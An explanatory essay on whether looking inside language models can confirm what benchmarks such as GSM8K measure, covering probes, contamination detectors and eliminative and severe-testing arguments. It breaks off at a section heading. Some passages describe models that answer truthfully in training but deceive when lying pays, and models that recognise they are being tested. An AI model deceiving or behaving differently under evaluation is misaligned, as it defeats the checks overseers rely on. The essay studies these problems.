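# Can looking inside an AI model confirm what an evaluation measures, or only rule out other explanations?

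## What does it mean for a test to measure honesty, reasoning or a dangerous skill?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring what the model does. A benchmark is an evaluation in a standard form, so that people can compare results across models. The score records behaviour, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly or the number of simulated break-ins it completed, but people who rely on scores usually want to know whether the model is honest, can reason, or could help someone carry out an attack. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside models, at the numbers a model computes while it works on a task, to find out whether a score supports such conclusions.

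GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems that has been public since 2021, is meant for studying multi-step reasoning. In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that a new large language model (a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to predict text) solves nearly all of the problems. A critic replies that the model may have seen the answers during training. The developer's researchers inspect the model's internal activity while it solves the problems and find no sign that it is recalling memorized answers. The developer concludes that GSM8K measures reasoning.

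The researchers showed only that they did not detect memorization on these problems with this method. Concluding that the model can reason assumes that the method would have detected memorization and that no other shortcut produced the answers. It also implies a prediction, because people expect a model that can reason to cope with problems quite unlike those on the test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K as a worked example and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They ask for more clarity when the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", as the developer's does.

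Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute, that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. He points out that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark but do care whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance.

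### Constructs, confounds and two ways for a test to fail

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from people's answers to test questions. They call a property inferred this way a construct. Honesty, reasoning and skill at cyberattack are also constructs when people attribute them to an AI model. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of its construct. A confound is something else that could produce the same score, as memorized answers could in the GSM8K case.

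Validity in this sense belongs to the interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), which shaped much later practice in educational testing, argues that the meaning of a score has to be valid, as does any action people take because of that meaning. The same GSM8K scores can therefore be good evidence about school arithmetic and poor evidence about reasoning. Theorists still disagree about whether an interpretation is ultimately made valid by the construct's place in a network of related measurements, a sound argument for a particular use, or a real attribute that causes the score.

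Messick named two major threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. A model could do well on every variant without showing researchers how it handles care, virtue or the moral codes of other cultures.

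The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct changes the score. It can raise scores, as in two of Messick's examples that resemble familiar problems in AI evaluation. In one, a reader already knows the passage in a comprehension test, and in the other, a musician has practised her sight-reading piece. Lin reports a case from a series of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. The open model LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most of the tests but beat both humans and GPT-4 on the difficult faux pas test, which depends on whether a character knew that a remark would hurt. The researchers traced the result to a rigid bias towards attributing ignorance to characters, which gave the right answer on the original items. When they added stories in which the character evidently did know, the model failed to adjust.

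Irrelevant features of a test can also lower scores. As Lin recounts, one group of researchers took language models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles as a sign of basic limits on their reasoning. A later critique argued that some of the Tower of Hanoi answers had hit a cap on output length, and that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Such errors make a model look less capable than it is, so in a test of a dangerous skill they would make it look safer than it is.

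Whether something counts as a confound depends on how one defines the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but should be covered by a test of broader "mathematical power". GSM8K has the same ambiguity. Its makers attribute the difficulty of the problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend assessing how much each contributes. Even if an internal check showed that a model succeeds largely because it reads well, inspecting the model could not settle whether reading well is part of the reasoning that GSM8K is meant to measure. Someone would still have to decide that.

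### What researchers can see and change inside a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and then stay fixed. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers that change them. The intermediate lists are called activations. They change with every input, and what the model writes next depends on them, so they are the natural place to look for how it reached an answer.

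In probing, researchers collect a model's activations on two kinds of input, such as true and false statements, and train a simple classifier (the probe) to tell the two apart. If the probe also correctly classifies statements that weren't in its training data, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

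Steering is an intervention on a model's activations. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to some property, often by subtracting the average activations on one kind of input from the average on another. They then add or subtract that direction while the model runs and check whether the related behaviour strengthens or weakens.

Ablation means disabling a chosen part of the model, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing which behaviour changes. If the model can no longer add but still writes fluent French, the disabled part probably mattered for addition. Lin lists ablation as one way to isolate what a specific mechanism contributes to a result.

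A single number in a model's list of activations rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers try to break the activations into readable pieces called sparse features. They train a second network to rebuild each list from a large dictionary of learned patterns, using only a few at a time, which is why they call the features sparse. They then name each pattern after the kind of text that activates it, and can strengthen or suppress it as in steering.

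An internal check is any inspection of a model's internals, or any intervention on them, that researchers make to learn what produced the model's behaviour on a test. Researchers choose the names used in these methods. They call a probe a "truth probe" because they trained it on sentences labelled true and false, but it might have picked up something that merely accompanies truth in those sentences, such as how commonplace they sound. Construct validity is therefore an issue for internal checks as well as for the test.

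### Evidence from response processes

Teachers have always known that a pupil can reach a right answer by working it out, by guessing or by remembering last year's paper. Educational testing has a formal category for evidence on this point. It appears in AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition recognises five types of validity evidence, which Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, illustrate one by one:

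- test content, for example an analysis of whether the topics and task types belong to the construct;
- response processes, for example eye-tracking to see how test-takers read a passage;
- internal structure, for example a check that items work the same way for different groups;
- relations to external criteria, for example the link between test scores and later grades;
- consequences, for example a study of what people do with the scores.

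According to *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014), response processes became an explicit source of validity evidence only in the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. This evidence concerns how well the construct fits what test-takers actually do as they respond. Testers can collect it by asking people how they solved an item, keeping successive drafts of an essay, tracking eye movements or timing answers. Messick had already ranked direct study of these processes as possibly the most illuminating evidence, ahead of group comparisons and experiments that try to raise or lower scores.

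The developers of a test for adults in basic education in Massachusetts wanted to claim that its scores reflected proficiency in mathematics and reading. According to Padilla and Benítez, they listed other possible explanations for the scores, such as people guessing without reading the questions, not being seriously engaged, or having too little time. They then examined response times and could reject these explanations. This strengthened their claim, but response times like these give little idea of what people who did read the questions were thinking.

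Such studies are rare even for human tests. One review that Padilla and Benítez cite found response-process evidence in 1.8% of papers on test validity, and their own search of the literature since 1999 found only 63 validation studies of this kind. Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers have no consensus on what counts as response-process data.

Internal checks seem to be the AI counterpart of this category because they also examine how the test-taker reached the answer. Lin applies the category directly to language models. He worries about what he calls mechanistic substitution, in which the computation that generates an output differs from the psychological process assumed in interpreting the score. He compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his handler's involuntary movements. Because Hans's answers were correct, counting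 them could not reveal this, and someone had to study how he produced them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the nearest thing to asking a model how it solved a problem. With people, testers use the think-aloud method, in which a person says whatever comes to mind during a task. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* explains that the method has strict rules because asking people to explain or justify their thinking can make them rely on memory and distort the sequence of thought under study. A model's written reasoning may likewise not faithfully reflect its internal computation, which *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) treats as an obstacle to any evaluation of process. Activations do not depend on the model's account of itself. Unlike an examiner testing a person,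 researchers can also record a model's activations in full, run the same item again with one component disabled, and compare the results.

The parallel is limited because researchers have no established theory of what honesty or reasoning should look like in a language model's activations. A tester who times a pupil or listens to her think aloud can compare the pupil's behavior with an established theory of how people read or do arithmetic. Lin argues that researchers cannot simply assume that language models have human psychological attributes, and proposes that they develop "computational analogs", versions of a construct that keep its explanatory role without assuming a human-like mechanism.

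### How often benchmark authors argue for validity

Bean and colleagues provide the best available evidence of how researchers usually design benchmarks. They searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out articles that clearly did not fit, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each article defined what its benchmark was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how answers were scored and what the article claimed.

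About half of the articles (53.4%) presented some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. This evidence could be as little as using real-world tasks, or suggesting that the design captured what users want better than earlier designs did. Just over a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

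Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a broadly agreed definition. Benchmarks of alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values, often try to measure contested properties such as harmlessness. The choice of tasks can also weaken a benchmark. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% took their items only from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

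These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, so its percentages are a poor guide to the tests that companies run privately for dangerous skills. Still, internal checks might help to fill the gap it documents. Bean and colleagues write that for many properties, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Yet they list face, predictive, content, ecological, convergent and discriminant validity as the basis for their questionnaire, and leave out evidence from response processes.

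### Two positions

Researchers who want to use internal checks in this way can hold one of two views of what the checks achieve.

On the first view, internal checks can only rule out other explanations. A check can show that a particular confound did not produce a score, and confidence in the intended explanation may grow as others are ruled out. But researchers can check only for confounds they have thought of, and they keep finding new ones in language models. Lin describes a study in which models seemed to hold human-like moral preferences until other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of the preferences. Few people would have anticipated that confound. Someone who holds this view can also argue that "reasoning" and "honesty" are names for broad patterns of behaviour, and that nothing researchers find in a model's activations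 is labelled with those names.

On the second view, an internal check can sometimes confirm what a test measures. Researchers would have positive evidence that the construct is at work if they identified the mechanism that produces the answers, showed that it works as a theory of the construct predicts, and found that changing it changes the score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, says this argument is available to people who think a valid test needs a real attribute that causes its scores. He does not find it convincing so far, because existing results mainly concern narrow matters such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or the addition of numbers. He says his assessment would change if researchers found robust mappings between structures inside a model and the behaviour that people associate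 with a complex capability such as reasoning.

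## Does excluding a rival explanation confirm the intended one?

Even if internal checks can only rule out other explanations, someone might try to confirm the intended one by ruling out all the others. Philosophers call this eliminative inference. It involves listing the explanations that could account for the evidence, excluding all but one, and accepting the one that remains. For example, when a car won't start, a mechanic might find that the battery and starter motor work and conclude that the fuel pump has failed. The developer in the GSM8K case did the same with two explanations, memorization and reasoning.

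If a list of possible explanations is complete and all but one are soundly excluded, the remaining one must be true. The French physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that physicists could ever draw up such a list. According to the philosopher Donald Gillies, Duhem thought a "crucial experiment" required listing every hypothesis that could account for a group of phenomena and refuting all but one. Competing hypotheses in physics usually leave room for a third possibility, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry. Marshall (2021) quotes Duhem's example of light in the seminar handout *Stanford*. Light might be a swarm of projectiles or a wave in some medium, but Duhem asked whether it was "forbidden to be anything else at all". Quantum physics later gave an account of light that matches neither description.

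### Explanations that nobody has listed

Education researchers have long worked with incomplete lists of rival explanations. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, wrote that experiments never strictly confirm a theory and can only fail to disconfirm it. But they held that a theory is better confirmed when fewer plausible rival hypotheses remain. By "plausible" they meant rivals that researchers would be willing to treat as established empirical laws. For example, drug trials include a placebo group because patients often respond to knowing they are being treated, and experiments on removing brain tissue include sham operations because the shock of surgery can have its own effects. Campbell and Stanley noted that even a good control only makes a rival implausible, since the rival might still have produced the result through some complicated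 coincidence.

This standard works best in a field where researchers have had time to learn which rival explanations to take seriously. West and Thoemmes (2010), in *Campbell's and Rubin's perspectives on causal inference*, write that Campbell and his colleagues spent 50 years refining their list of threats to validity, which Campbell called an accumulation of researchers' criticisms of work in their own field. Researchers who evaluate large language models have had only a few years to accumulate such criticisms.

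The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) argues that even mature sciences have incomplete lists of rival explanations. Scientists may have refuted every rival they can think of and still face what he calls unconceived alternatives, theories that fit the existing evidence equally well but that nobody has thought of yet. His evidence is historical. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of mechanics, which passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

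Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, answers that doubters should produce a rival explanation before they ask anyone to give up a well-supported theory. In Marshall's summary, Kyle Stanford replies that a list of explanations can be incomplete even when nobody can name what is missing. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects instead that the history shows at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, not that any exist now. The article also suggests that scientists could eventually gain evidence that their list is complete, for example if a theory stayed stable through long and vigorous attempts to replace it. Explanations of how language models answer test questions have no such record yet.

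Kyle Stanford accepts elimination where people can state all the possibilities clearly, but objects to its use for fundamental theories about remote parts of nature. The mechanic can rely on elimination because cars fail to start in a limited number of familiar ways. Whether a model saw a particular answer during training is a question much like hers. How the model solves thousands of problems it never saw is more like the question about light, because nobody has a tested theory of all the ways a large language model could arrive at a right answer.

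### A worked example

Invented probabilities can illustrate how much an incomplete list of explanations matters. Suppose that before any internal check, a researcher assigns a probability of 0.30 to reasoning as the source of the GSM8K scores, 0.40 to memorization, and 0.30 to all other explanations together, including any that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this last category the catch-all hypothesis. For simplicity, suppose also that exactly one of the three is true, although a real model might reason through some problems and remember others.

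Her check detects memorization in 90% of the cases where it is present (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where it is absent. She runs it on the model and the result is negative.

She applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a negative result if that explanation were true. The product is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for reasoning, the same for the catch-all covering all other explanations, and 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 for memorization. Dividing each product by their total, 0.61, gives new probabilities of about 0.47 for reasoning, 0.07 for memorization and 0.47 for the catch-all.

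The negative result therefore confirms reasoning in a weak sense, since it raises the probability of reasoning from 0.30 to 0.47. But it raises the probability of the catch-all by the same amount. The two started at even odds and remain there, because a check for memorization gives the same results whether the model reasons or does something nobody has considered. Even a check that never missed memorization would raise the probability of reasoning only to 0.50. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* shows more generally that if the catch-all is about as probable as the best available theory, eliminating the other theories cannot raise the best one's probability above roughly one half.

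If the check's sensitivity were only 50%, the same negative result would raise the probability of reasoning to about 0.37 and leave that of memorization at 0.26. A developer who reports only that the check found nothing omits its sensitivity, so readers can't tell which of these two outcomes applies.

| Explanation of the score | Before any check | Negative result, 90% sensitivity | Negative result, 50% sensitivity |
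|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Memorization | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Everything else | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Excluding more explanations helps if the researcher can name part of the catch-all. Suppose she assigns half of it, 0.15, to one shortcut, choosing the arithmetic operation from keywords such as "altogether" or "left". She builds a check for this shortcut with the same error rates as the 90% memorization check and errors independent of it, and this check also comes back negative. The probability of reasoning rises to about 0.59. The explanations she still hasn't named have a probability of about 0.30, half that of reasoning, the same ratio as before she ran either check. Her confidence in reasoning therefore still depends heavily on her initial guess at the probability of explanations she hadn't thought of.

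### A check for the construct itself

Suppose she also has a check for reasoning, which comes back positive in 80% of cases where reasoning produced the score and 20% of cases where anything else did. She runs it after the original negative result for memorization, and it comes back positive. If the two checks err independently, the odds between reasoning and the catch-all go from even to 4 to 1 (80/20), and the probability of reasoning rises to about 0.78. The memorization check could not have changed those odds, however accurate it was, because it could not distinguish reasoning from the catch-all.

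The gain depends on the two rates. If the check also gives a positive result in 60% of the other cases, the odds move only to 4 to 3 and the probability of reasoning reaches about 0.54. If it does so in 80% of them, the positive result provides no evidence of reasoning. This could easily happen, because a probe trained to recognise multi-step reasoning might respond to long answers or to text with many numbers, which a model can produce without reasoning.

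She can't find out how often this happens from the GSM8K results, because she doesn't yet know whether reasoning produced them. She needs other cases with ground truth, meaning that she already knows from independent evidence what produced the answers. She needs cases of real reasoning to estimate the 80%, and cases in which something else produced equally good answers to estimate the 20%.

The 20% is hard to estimate because it is an average over the whole catch-all. She can build models that use known shortcuts and count how often her check is wrongly positive, but she can't build one that uses a shortcut nobody has thought of. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that a catch-all makes no specific predictions, since it covers every way the named theories could be false. Unconceived alternatives are therefore a problem for positive checks too. A positive check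 can still count against an alternative nobody has named if that alternative would rarely produce a positive result. To believe that it rarely would, she has to assume that the shortcuts she couldn't test resemble the ones she could.

### What researchers can plant in a model

A negative result for memorization still leaves some probability of memorization, which was 0.07 in the worked example and 0.26 with a poorer check. It therefore doesn't refute memorization the way one counterexample refutes a general claim. Many people would explain the difference between excluding and confirming by that logic, since no number of successes proves a general claim. Campbell and Stanley drew on this tradition and cited Karl Popper, its best-known defender. But the researcher used the same formula to exclude memorization as she did to confirm reasoning, and both times she needed to know how often her check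 was wrong. Excluding and confirming differ in whether she can obtain the cases she needs to find that out.

An evaluator can create known cases of memorization by training a copy of the model on the answers to problems it previously failed, until it repeats them. Because she knows which answers she planted, she can measure how often her check detects them. A case in which researchers deliberately plant a confound is called a positive control. Planted memories might be easier to detect than those a model picks up in ordinary training, so the measured detection rate may overstate how well the check works on ordinary memorization.

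Nobody knows how to plant honesty in a model with the same certainty. Developers can train a model until it answers a large set of questions truthfully. That model might be honest, or it might give true answers because they earned reward in training, and deceive people once lying earned more reward. Both kinds of model would answer the training questions the same way, so researchers can't tell from the answers which kind they have made. To look for honesty in the model's activations, they would need a measure they already trusted, but they wanted the model in order to test such a measure. Researchers have a similar problem with deception, because they often lack reliable labels for when a model is deceiving someone.

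This explains why internal checks have so far been better at excluding than at confirming, and why there are exceptions. Some constructs are easy to produce deliberately. A programmer can write a program that is certain to add two numbers by carrying digits, which gives researchers a known case for developing a check for that procedure. Some confounds are hard to plant or remove, such as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. Researchers can tell a model that it is taking a test, but if they don't, the model may still work it out. Better methods of producing models with known properties would therefore reduce the asymmetry, which they couldn't do if it came from logic alone.

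### When elimination is enough

Elimination alone can confirm an explanation if the list of rivals is exhaustive. If the researcher in the worked example had good grounds for dropping the catch-all, the starting probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, would be about 0.43 for reasoning and 0.57 for memorization. The same negative result, at 90% sensitivity, would then raise the probability of reasoning to 0.88 without any positive check.

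Physicists have come closer to exhaustive lists than Duhem expected. In the talk described in UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the philosopher Chris Smeenk draws on tests of general relativity since the 1960s. Physicists carried out many of these tests within the parametrized post-Newtonian framework, which represents a wide range of possible theories of gravity by different values of the same few numbers. When a measurement fixes one of these numbers, it excludes every theory in the range that has a different value, including theories nobody has written down. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton have defended elimination with cases of this sort. As Marshall reports it, Kyle Stanford replies that even an exhaustive range rests on background theory, which may itself have unconceived alternatives. Researchers who study language models do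 not yet have that background theory, and nobody has found a few numbers that describe all the ways a model could solve a word problem.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, offers a defence that does not need a complete list of rival explanations. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, objects that Bayesian accounts require scientists to assign probabilities to an exhaustive set of hypotheses. She proposes that a result is good evidence that an error is absent if the procedure did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, turn this into a definition. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were it false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well. Severity describes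 how well a procedure has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

One informal example is a student who earns a very high score on a challenging test. If it would be extraordinary for someone who hadn't mastered most of the material to score so high, her score is good evidence that she has mastered it. Teachers can judge this because they have seen many students who hadn't mastered the material take such tests. The inference is much weaker for a language model, because it may have been trained on the questions and answers, and nobody knows the full range of shortcuts it could use.

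In the worked example, the claim that the model did not memorize the answers has passed a fairly severe test by Mayo's standard, because the check would have detected memorization 90% of the time. But the check did not severely test the claim that the model can reason, since it would still have been negative 95% of the time if some unlisted shortcut had produced the scores. When the developer conflated the two claims and concluded that GSM8K measures reasoning, he committed what Mayo and Spanos call a fallacy of acceptance, which is to treat a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

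Severe testing also offers an answer to the objection that results might always look as if a hypothesis were true when it is false. Mayo (2021), replying to the philosopher Alan Chalmers, argues that anyone could say this about any hypothesis, so if the objection counted, nobody could ever corroborate a true one. The mere possibility of an unlisted explanation is therefore no reason to reject a well-tested claim about a model. But researchers keep finding specific, testable confounds in language models, such as sensitivity to option labels, so a person who expects more of them is extrapolating from experience.

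A severity of 90% also depends on how the researcher arrived at her result. Rubin (2025) lists data dredging, cherry-picking and selective reporting among the practices that can make a procedure more likely to pass a false hypothesis. Researchers who run internal checks have many opportunities for this, because they choose which layer to examine, how to train the probe and where to set the alarm threshold. If she tried twenty combinations of these choices and reported one that found no memorization, the sensitivity she measured for a single combination would no longer apply.

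Critics of severe testing object that it does not account for how common an error is to begin with. If the researcher started out 95% sure that the model had memorized the answers, as she might with a benchmark that has long been public, the same negative result would lower that probability to about 67%. The claim that the model had not memorized them would have passed the same test but would probably still be false. The philosopher Corey Dethier finds that one well-known version of this objection rests on a misunderstanding of the statistical theory, and that a refined version relies on largely undefended assumptions about what people want from evidence. He thinks Mayo's own arguments are no more decisive. The starting probability does matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular score, because they want to know how likely it is that memorization produced it.

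Campbell and Stanley also describe how several imperfect studies can together support a conclusion. If each study has a different weakness, a critic needs a separate rival explanation for each one, while the intended explanation covers them all. They mention a review of research on maternal deprivation that reached its conclusion this way. An evaluator could do the same by combining newly written problems, old problems with changed numbers, and internal checks for several shortcuts. This helps only if the weaknesses really are different, and a single shortcut that nobody checked for would explain all the results if it worked on every problem. Campbell and Stanley also warn that favoring an explanation because it is simpler often leads to the wrong conclusion in particular cases.

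### AI evaluations that could meet these conditions

An evaluator can list nearly all the rival explanations if he asks a narrow enough question. Suppose he generates random multiplication problems, with numbers so long that almost none of the problems can have appeared in any text, and gives them to a model without a calculator or other tools. The model can't have stored the answers, and it would almost never guess them correctly. If it gets them right, it must be computing them somehow, and the evaluator has confirmed this by elimination, without looking inside the model.

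"Computing them somehow" covers any procedure that reliably gives the right answer. To say that the model reasons, the evaluator has to say which of these procedures count as reasoning and show that the model uses one of them. The other procedures are then rival explanations, and the evaluator may not have thought of them all, so ruling out the known ones isn't enough without positive evidence about the procedure the model uses.

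An evaluation can meet Mayo's condition when it makes a claim about a particular confound that researchers know how to plant in models and problems similar to those under test. The claim that memorization did not produce the scores on a given set of problems can meet it. A claim that a model is honest is much harder to test severely. The test would have to be very likely to expose a dishonest model that gives the same answers as an honest one, and researchers could measure that likelihood only on models they already knew to be dishonest in that way.

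## When does a negative internal check exclude memorization or a shortcut?

To exclude memorization in the GSM8K case, the developer concluded from its method finding no memorization that the model did not memorize these problems, and then that memorization did not raise the score. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

A negative result is evidence against memorization only if the method is sensitive enough to detect it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, credits Magar and Schwartz with distinguishing between memorizing test items and using them. They showed that models can memorize test items without the memory changing their answers. The developer could therefore defend the score by showing either that the model memorized nothing or that what it memorized did not affect the score.

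He would also have to say what he means by memorization. Training data is contaminated if it includes test items or close variants of them, but a model can learn from such items without being able to recite them. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes small language models trained for three passes over GSM8K problems. One detector sampled several answers from each model and checked them for near-identical wording, a sign of recitation. Its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance, for every model size and amount of contamination tested. Simpler methods, such as measuring how much probability a model assigned to the text of a problem, performed well above chance.

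### A detector that reads activations

Most contamination detectors examine only what a model writes. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examine how an answer forms inside the model. They expect a model recalling a stored answer to settle on it in earlier layers than a model working it out. They take the activations after each layer, just before the model answers a maths problem, and convert them into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to answer from that layer. They keep only the probabilities of the ten digits, and record how concentrated these are and how they change from layer to layer. A small neural network learns to classify the resulting pattern as contaminated or clean.

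He and colleagues tested the detector on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, three from the Qwen family and Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't know what was in the models' training data, so they labelled problems using the models' behaviour and the problems' dates. A problem from Math500 or the 1983 to 2024 AIME competitions counted as contaminated if the model completed it word for word when given part of the text. The clean problems came from AIME 2025 and two other sets that they describe as newer than the models. Depending on the model, the detector flagged 87.5% to 95.7% of the contaminated problems in their original wording and 5.6% to 14.8% of the clean ones.

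Differences between the two sets of problems may explain part of this success. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues on text that researchers had divided by date into seen and unseen sets. A classifier with no access to the model could often tell the sets apart, because topics and style change over time. A model might also reach its answer early on an easy problem, whether or not it had seen the problem before.

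The same article reports a positive control, whose results give much less reason to rely on a negative finding. He and colleagues further trained Llama-3.1-8B for 32 passes over a set of target problems and applied the same detector before and after. The detector flagged 2.2% of the problems before the training and between 14.9% and 45.1% afterwards, depending on how many weights the training could change. In the setting where it flagged 45.1%, the model could complete 78.5% of the problems word for word, so the detector missed at least a third of the problems even though the model could recite them.

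He and colleagues reasonably take the increase as causal evidence that exposure strengthens the pattern they look for. But the detector still missed more than half of the problems in the training set. Some of these misses could be excusable, because the article doesn't specify whether the training text included the answers. If it didn't, the model had no stored answers for the detector to find.

### How a check can miss memorization

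Whether a check finds memorization can depend on the detector's design. He et al. gave the same measurements to three small detectors. One that read the layers in order ranked a contaminated problem above a clean one 96% of the time. Another, which first averaged the measurements over all the layers, did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. A team that tried only the averaging detector could easily have concluded that memorization leaves no trace in these models. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the activations. Braun notes that when a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form or at a different token.

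The choice of layers matters too. When He and colleagues used only the first third of Qwen-2.5-7B's layers, the detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 68.7%, compared with 95.2% when they used all the layers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the best layer for a probe of evaluation awareness changed with model size, so a layer that works well in one model may be the wrong one in another.

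Each method also covers only part of what a model might represent. LogitTrace follows digits, so it can't examine a question whose answer is a word. Researchers who use sparse features can find a pattern for "I have seen this before" only if their dictionary contains one, and training the dictionary doesn't guarantee that it does.

Test items often reach the training data in altered form, as paraphrases, translations or forum discussions. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, to Llama 2's training data raised the model's accuracy from around 50% to nearly 89%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination, and that detectors that look for exact overlap become less reliable on paraphrases. Activation-based detectors have a milder version of this weakness. When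 He and colleagues reworded the problems shown to Qwen-2.5-7B, their detection rate fell from 95.6% to 63.1%, and with French translations it fell to 20.0%. Some of that drop may not be error, since a model that remembers a problem in English might still have to work out the French version.

Later training can also hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that detectors could find contamination from an early stage of training until reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, concealed it. It mainly faults methods that rely on output probabilities, so activations might retain more of the evidence. *LaRA* (2026) proposes an activation-based method for detecting contamination during reinforcement learning. It notes that two earlier internal methods learned from text labeled as seen or unseen, labels that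 an outside evaluator rarely has.

### A direction for reasoning and recall

Besides detecting particular test items, researchers can look for a general sign of whether a model is reasoning or remembering. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model questions that call for reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and questions that call for factual recall, such as the name of a capital city. They subtracted the average activations on the recall questions from the average on the reasoning questions to get a direction.

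MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, contains both recall and reasoning questions, so Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each one from 0 for recall to 1 for reasoning. The ratings agreed well with the questions' positions along the direction, with a rank correlation (1 means two rankings match perfectly) of 0.84 for the Llama model and 0.75 for the Mistral model. Adding the direction to the Llama model's activations, at a strength tuned on separate questions, also raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%.

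The labels don't let the developer use this direction to show that his model reasoned its way through GSM8K, because they record the type of question, not how the model answered it. Every GSM8K problem counts as reasoning, including any that the model had memorized, so a model reciting answers could still land on the reasoning side because the questions look like maths problems. Hong and colleagues argue that the direction isn't superficial, since it separated the two groups across subjects, formats and languages. That makes simple differences in wording a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how the direction treats a problem that a model is known to have memorized.

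One experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to testing recall of particular items. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates new versions of GSM8K problems by changing the numbers and other details. Suppressing the direction reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and mild suppression even improved GSM8K scores slightly. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered from memory. The results fit that suspicion, but without known cases of memorization, we can't tell how often the method would detect it.

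A direction that passed such a test would need testing again after further training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) starts from the view that one direction can separate reasoning questions from recall questions, and examines whether training changes that direction.

### The dead salmon and the random network

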